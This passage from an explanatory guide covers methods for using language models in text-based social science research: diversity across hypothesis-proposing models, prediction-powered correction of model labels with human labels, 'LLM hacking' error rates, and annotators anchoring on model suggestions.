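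This loss can be expressed as a number of examples. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures a model's prior knowledge by its equivalent sample size, the number of examples that an algorithm trained only on data from the task would need to predict equally well. The same approach can be applied to hypotheses. If a model's prior correctly favours one rule over another by 100 to 1, hiding the topic discards information equivalent to 230 ordinary jokes. If the prior favours the wrong rule by that much, it would take 230 jokes to bring the two rules level, and hiding the topic avoids the need for them. The researcher usually doesn't know which case applies.

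Hiding the topic may not work, because a model that reads thirty jokes will recognise them as jokes and may guess that one group was more popular. It is probably safer to generate some hypotheses with the topic and some without, and use held-out votes to choose between them.

### Using several proposers

Suppose a model has a 0.16% chance of proposing a certain explanation on each attempt, like the model in the earlier example that gave an explanation a prior of 0.001 and responded weakly to the data. A second proposer with a 5% chance per attempt has a 40% chance of proposing it at least once in ten attempts. The first model would need about 320 attempts to have the same chance. Adding a second proposer can therefore help a lot, but it adds almost nothing if its prior is the same as the first model's.

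The largest study of how much models' ideas differ, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), surveyed working scientists. The team started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed and its background, and the team removed passages that revealed the authors' own hypotheses. Then 26 models from eight providers proposed hypotheses. The team sent authors five hypotheses about their own paper, chosen to be as different as possible, and 6,749 scientists rated them.

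Models that answer without step-by-step reasoning proposed similar ideas to one another. Reasoning models proposed a wider range of ideas and differed from one another, from the other models, and from the scientists. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies, so switching providers does not reliably give a different prior.

Some kinds of hypothesis were rare whichever model the team used. According to the paper's abstract, no model spontaneously proposes null hypotheses, which claim that something has no effect (for example, that wordplay makes no difference to a joke's votes). The detailed results support a slightly weaker claim, that scientists seldom proposed null hypotheses and every model did so even less often. A researcher can ask a model for null hypotheses, but the survey didn't test this.

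A researcher who collects hypotheses from many sources and keeps those that seem most plausible will tend to keep familiar ones. In the ratings, scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and they gave more weight to whether an idea was probably true than to whether it was new. Having a model choose would not solve this, since no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality.

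In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked at the form of ideas instead. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science, they gave nine models the titles and abstracts of four to eight related earlier works, and each model proposed a new idea from these. Another model then labelled what kind of gap each idea addressed and how.

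Between 47.1% and 64.2% of the models' ideas were meant to connect existing lines of work, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Models combined or unified existing methods in 22.5% to 38.7% of cases, and humans in 5.1%. Humans more often replaced one part of a method or separated two things that earlier work had mixed up. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two models from different companies, also wrote ideas closer to each other than to the human idea for the same paper.

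Part of this difference may come from the set-up. The prompt asked for gaps across several papers, which encourages a model to connect them, although Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts. The human ideas had also passed peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. When two of the models were given summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, their ideas moved slightly further from the human ones.

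Turning on reasoning made this bias worse, raising the share of bridging ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This is compatible with the survey's seemingly contradictory result because the survey measured how far apart ideas were in meaning, and a set of ideas can cover many subjects while all proposing to combine two things. The survey also compared different models, whereas Chen and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same two models.

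Both studies concern research ideas, not explanations of a given dataset. A proposer given labelled jokes has evidence that could move it away from its prior, so neither study shows how similar its explanations would be to another model's. Still, the results are a reason to try a second proposer that works differently, such as a person or a statistical search, before adding a third or fourth language model.

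Testing more hypotheses also requires more data. If a researcher tests 100 hypotheses instead of one and wants to keep the overall risk of a false discovery at 5%, each hypothesis has to meet a much stricter significance threshold. The researcher then needs about 2.4 times as many held-out judgments to have the same chance of detecting a real effect.

### Correcting a model's labels with human ones

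Testing an explanation requires deciding which texts fit it. A model can label thousands of jokes cheaply but makes systematic mistakes, while people are more trustworthy but expensive. Statisticians have combined the two by having the model label everything and people label a random sample, which shows how far off the model is on average.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for a corrected mean:

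corrected mean = (average model label on the large set) − (average of model label minus human label on the sample)

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many high-vote jokes open like a sincere complaint. A model labels 10,000 of them and says yes to 32%. The researcher also has people and the model label another 400, chosen at random:

| | Model says yes | Model says no |
|---|---|---|
| People say yes | 72 | 8 |
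| People say no | 48 | 272 |

In the sample, the model says yes to 120 jokes (30%) and people say yes to 80 (20%), so the model is 10 points too high. The corrected mean is 32% − 10% = 22%. Its 95% margin of error depends on how much the model's errors vary and how many human labels there are:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / 400 + variance of the model's labels / 10,000)

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
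|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 32% | ±0.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 20% | ±3.9 points |
| Corrected mean | 22% | ±3.6 points |
| Corrected mean with a tuned weight | 21% | ±3.0 points |

Using only the model's labels gives the narrowest margin of error but the least accurate estimate. Labelling more jokes with the same model would narrow the margin further without correcting the estimate.

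In this example, the plain correction is barely better than using the human labels alone, and with a worse model it can be worse. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the model's contribution by a weight estimated from the data, which is about 0.55 here. If the model's labels are useless, the weight falls to about zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many human labels a model can save. When the model has labelled far more texts than people have, the share saved is roughly the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human labels. In the example, the model agrees with people on 86% of jokes, but the squared correlation is only 0.43, so it saves about 43% of the human labels.

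Explaining votes usually means comparing two groups, and the model may make different mistakes in each, as it did with refugees and hosts in the Rohingya interviews. The researcher then has to correct each group using its own human-labeled sample. Otherwise, a model that too readily labels popular jokes as sincere complaints could make the groups appear to differ when they don't.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extend the idea to regressions, in which researchers relate a label to several variables at once. Their method, design-based supervised learning, gives every text a corrected label:

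corrected label = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability of choosing that text for human labelling. The prediction comes from a small model that learns to predict human labels from the language model's labels and other information. If people label 100 of 10,000 texts at random, π is 0.01, so each error they find counts 100 times to represent errors in the unchecked texts. A single corrected label can be a nonsensical value, such as 100 or −99, but averages of the corrected labels are unbiased.

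This works however biased the language model is, as long as the researcher knows π and every text has some chance of selection, so it would fail if people labeled only the easy texts. Egami and colleagues tested the method with 100 human labels per task. On detecting misinformation, the language model was right 77.6% of the time, but 95% confidence intervals based on its labels contained the true share of misinformation in only 0.6% of trials, compared with 96.2% with the correction. The typical error with the correction was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. On detecting toxic language, where the model was right only 56.6% of the time, the correction barely improved on human labels alone (4.9 points against 5.0).

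### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

Ludwig and colleagues put these corrections into a wider framework for economists that separates prediction from measurement. They treat generating hypotheses as a prediction problem, whose main danger is that the model has already seen the researcher's data. To avoid this, a researcher can use a model with fixed, published weights and test it only on texts that appeared after its release. For jokes, that would mean collecting new posts and votes instead of using those from 2008 to 2019.

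Measurement requires a validation sample, a set of texts that people have labelled. Without one, researchers can't tell how large the model's errors are or whom they affect. When Ludwig and colleagues changed the model or the wording of the prompt in studies of finance and politics, the estimated effects changed in size, statistical significance and direction. Estimates corrected with a validation sample were often more precise than estimates from the human labels alone.

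In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets and had 18 models repeat them with several prompts each. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. One such hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

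Conclusions based on model labels differed from those based on human labels about 31% of the time for the best models and half the time for the smallest. The 31% averages two error rates. GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, found an effect in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show an effect, it missed the effect in 32% of cases and reversed it in another 4%. Some of these disagreements are minor, because a tiny change can move a result across the 5% significance threshold. Newer models may do better, though the gains from larger models were already shrinking.

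Choosing a model and prompt after seeing the results makes false positives much more likely. For 94% of the hypotheses with no effect in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. A researcher who keeps adjusting the checker until a favourite explanation passes could therefore confirm almost any explanation. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried.

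They also compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the errors:

- Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without a correction, left false positives at 30% to 38%.
- Using 100 human labels and no model labels brought false positives down to about 10%.
- Statistical correction brought them down to similar levels, but missed up to 60 percentage points more real effects than the uncorrected mixture did.
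- Using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the overall rate of wrong conclusions to about 20%, the best result on average.

A correction misses effects because it accurately reflects how uncertain an estimate from 100 human labels is. Suppose an explanation fits 30% of high-vote jokes and 20% of low-vote jokes. With 50 human labels in each pile, the chance of detecting the difference is about 21%. Adding a model as good as the one in the earlier example raises it to about 34%. To reach 80%, a researcher needs about 580 human labels in total without the model, or about 330 with it.

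In theory, a well-tuned correction should never do worse in large samples than human labels alone. But results from Baumann and colleagues suggest that researchers shouldn't count on a gain with a few hundred labels, especially if the model is poor at the task.

None of these corrections supplies a missing concept, because they all start from a definition. Ludwig and colleagues, for example, ask researchers to say exactly what they would measure if they had unlimited time to read. If the proposer offered "uses surprise", the correction will accurately estimate how much more often popular jokes use surprise, but it won't suggest that popular jokes open like a sincere complaint. A small corrected difference does give the researcher a reason to search for another concept.

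### Writing first and reading the model's answer later

Corrections also rely on the human labels being independent of the model's. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when annotators see a model's suggestions first. In a pre-registered experiment, 410 online workers assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw the model's labels either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

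Workers who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. They felt more confident but were no faster. In the main experiment, they took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt on average, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions, though that included time spent answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The model appeared significantly more accurate when the team scored it against the assisted labels.

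This would undermine the corrections above. In the joke example, suppose people had seen the model's labels and accepted half of its mistakes. The measured error would fall from 10 points to 5, so the corrected mean would be 27% instead of 22%. The margin of error would also shrink, from 3.6 points to 2.7, because the model and the people would seem to agree more often.

Seeing a model's ideas first affects proposals too. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who used a language model before thinking of their own supporting ideas had ideas more similar to the model's than did people who used it afterwards. Schroeder and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues in which analysts who had seen a model's list of topics produced different lists from those who had not.

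The evidence from decisions made with AI advice is more mixed. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, cites one experiment in which making a provisional prediction first improved accuracy only marginally, and another that found no anchoring. It adds that reconsidering a finished judgment takes extra effort. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who decide first rely less on wrong advice, but experts who do so may also ignore advice more accurate than their own judgment. A researcher who lists hypotheses first may likewise dismiss a good one from the model, especially since the scientists in the survey preferred ideas like their own.

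Studies don't always keep human coding independent of the model's. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the first human annotator applied the codebook to survey answers after seeing the model's results, and the researchers warn that this may have contaminated the human codes. They had also tried letting a model develop codes alone. As it read more answers, its codes became too broad or repeated one another, and it rarely fixed them.

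Writing hypotheses before seeing the model's takes a researcher some hours or days of reading, and it only works if the researcher plans it from the start. For jokes, the researcher could read a sample and save some hypotheses before opening the model's list. The researcher would then test both lists the same way on held-out votes, because people who write first still have their own theories about what makes a joke funny.
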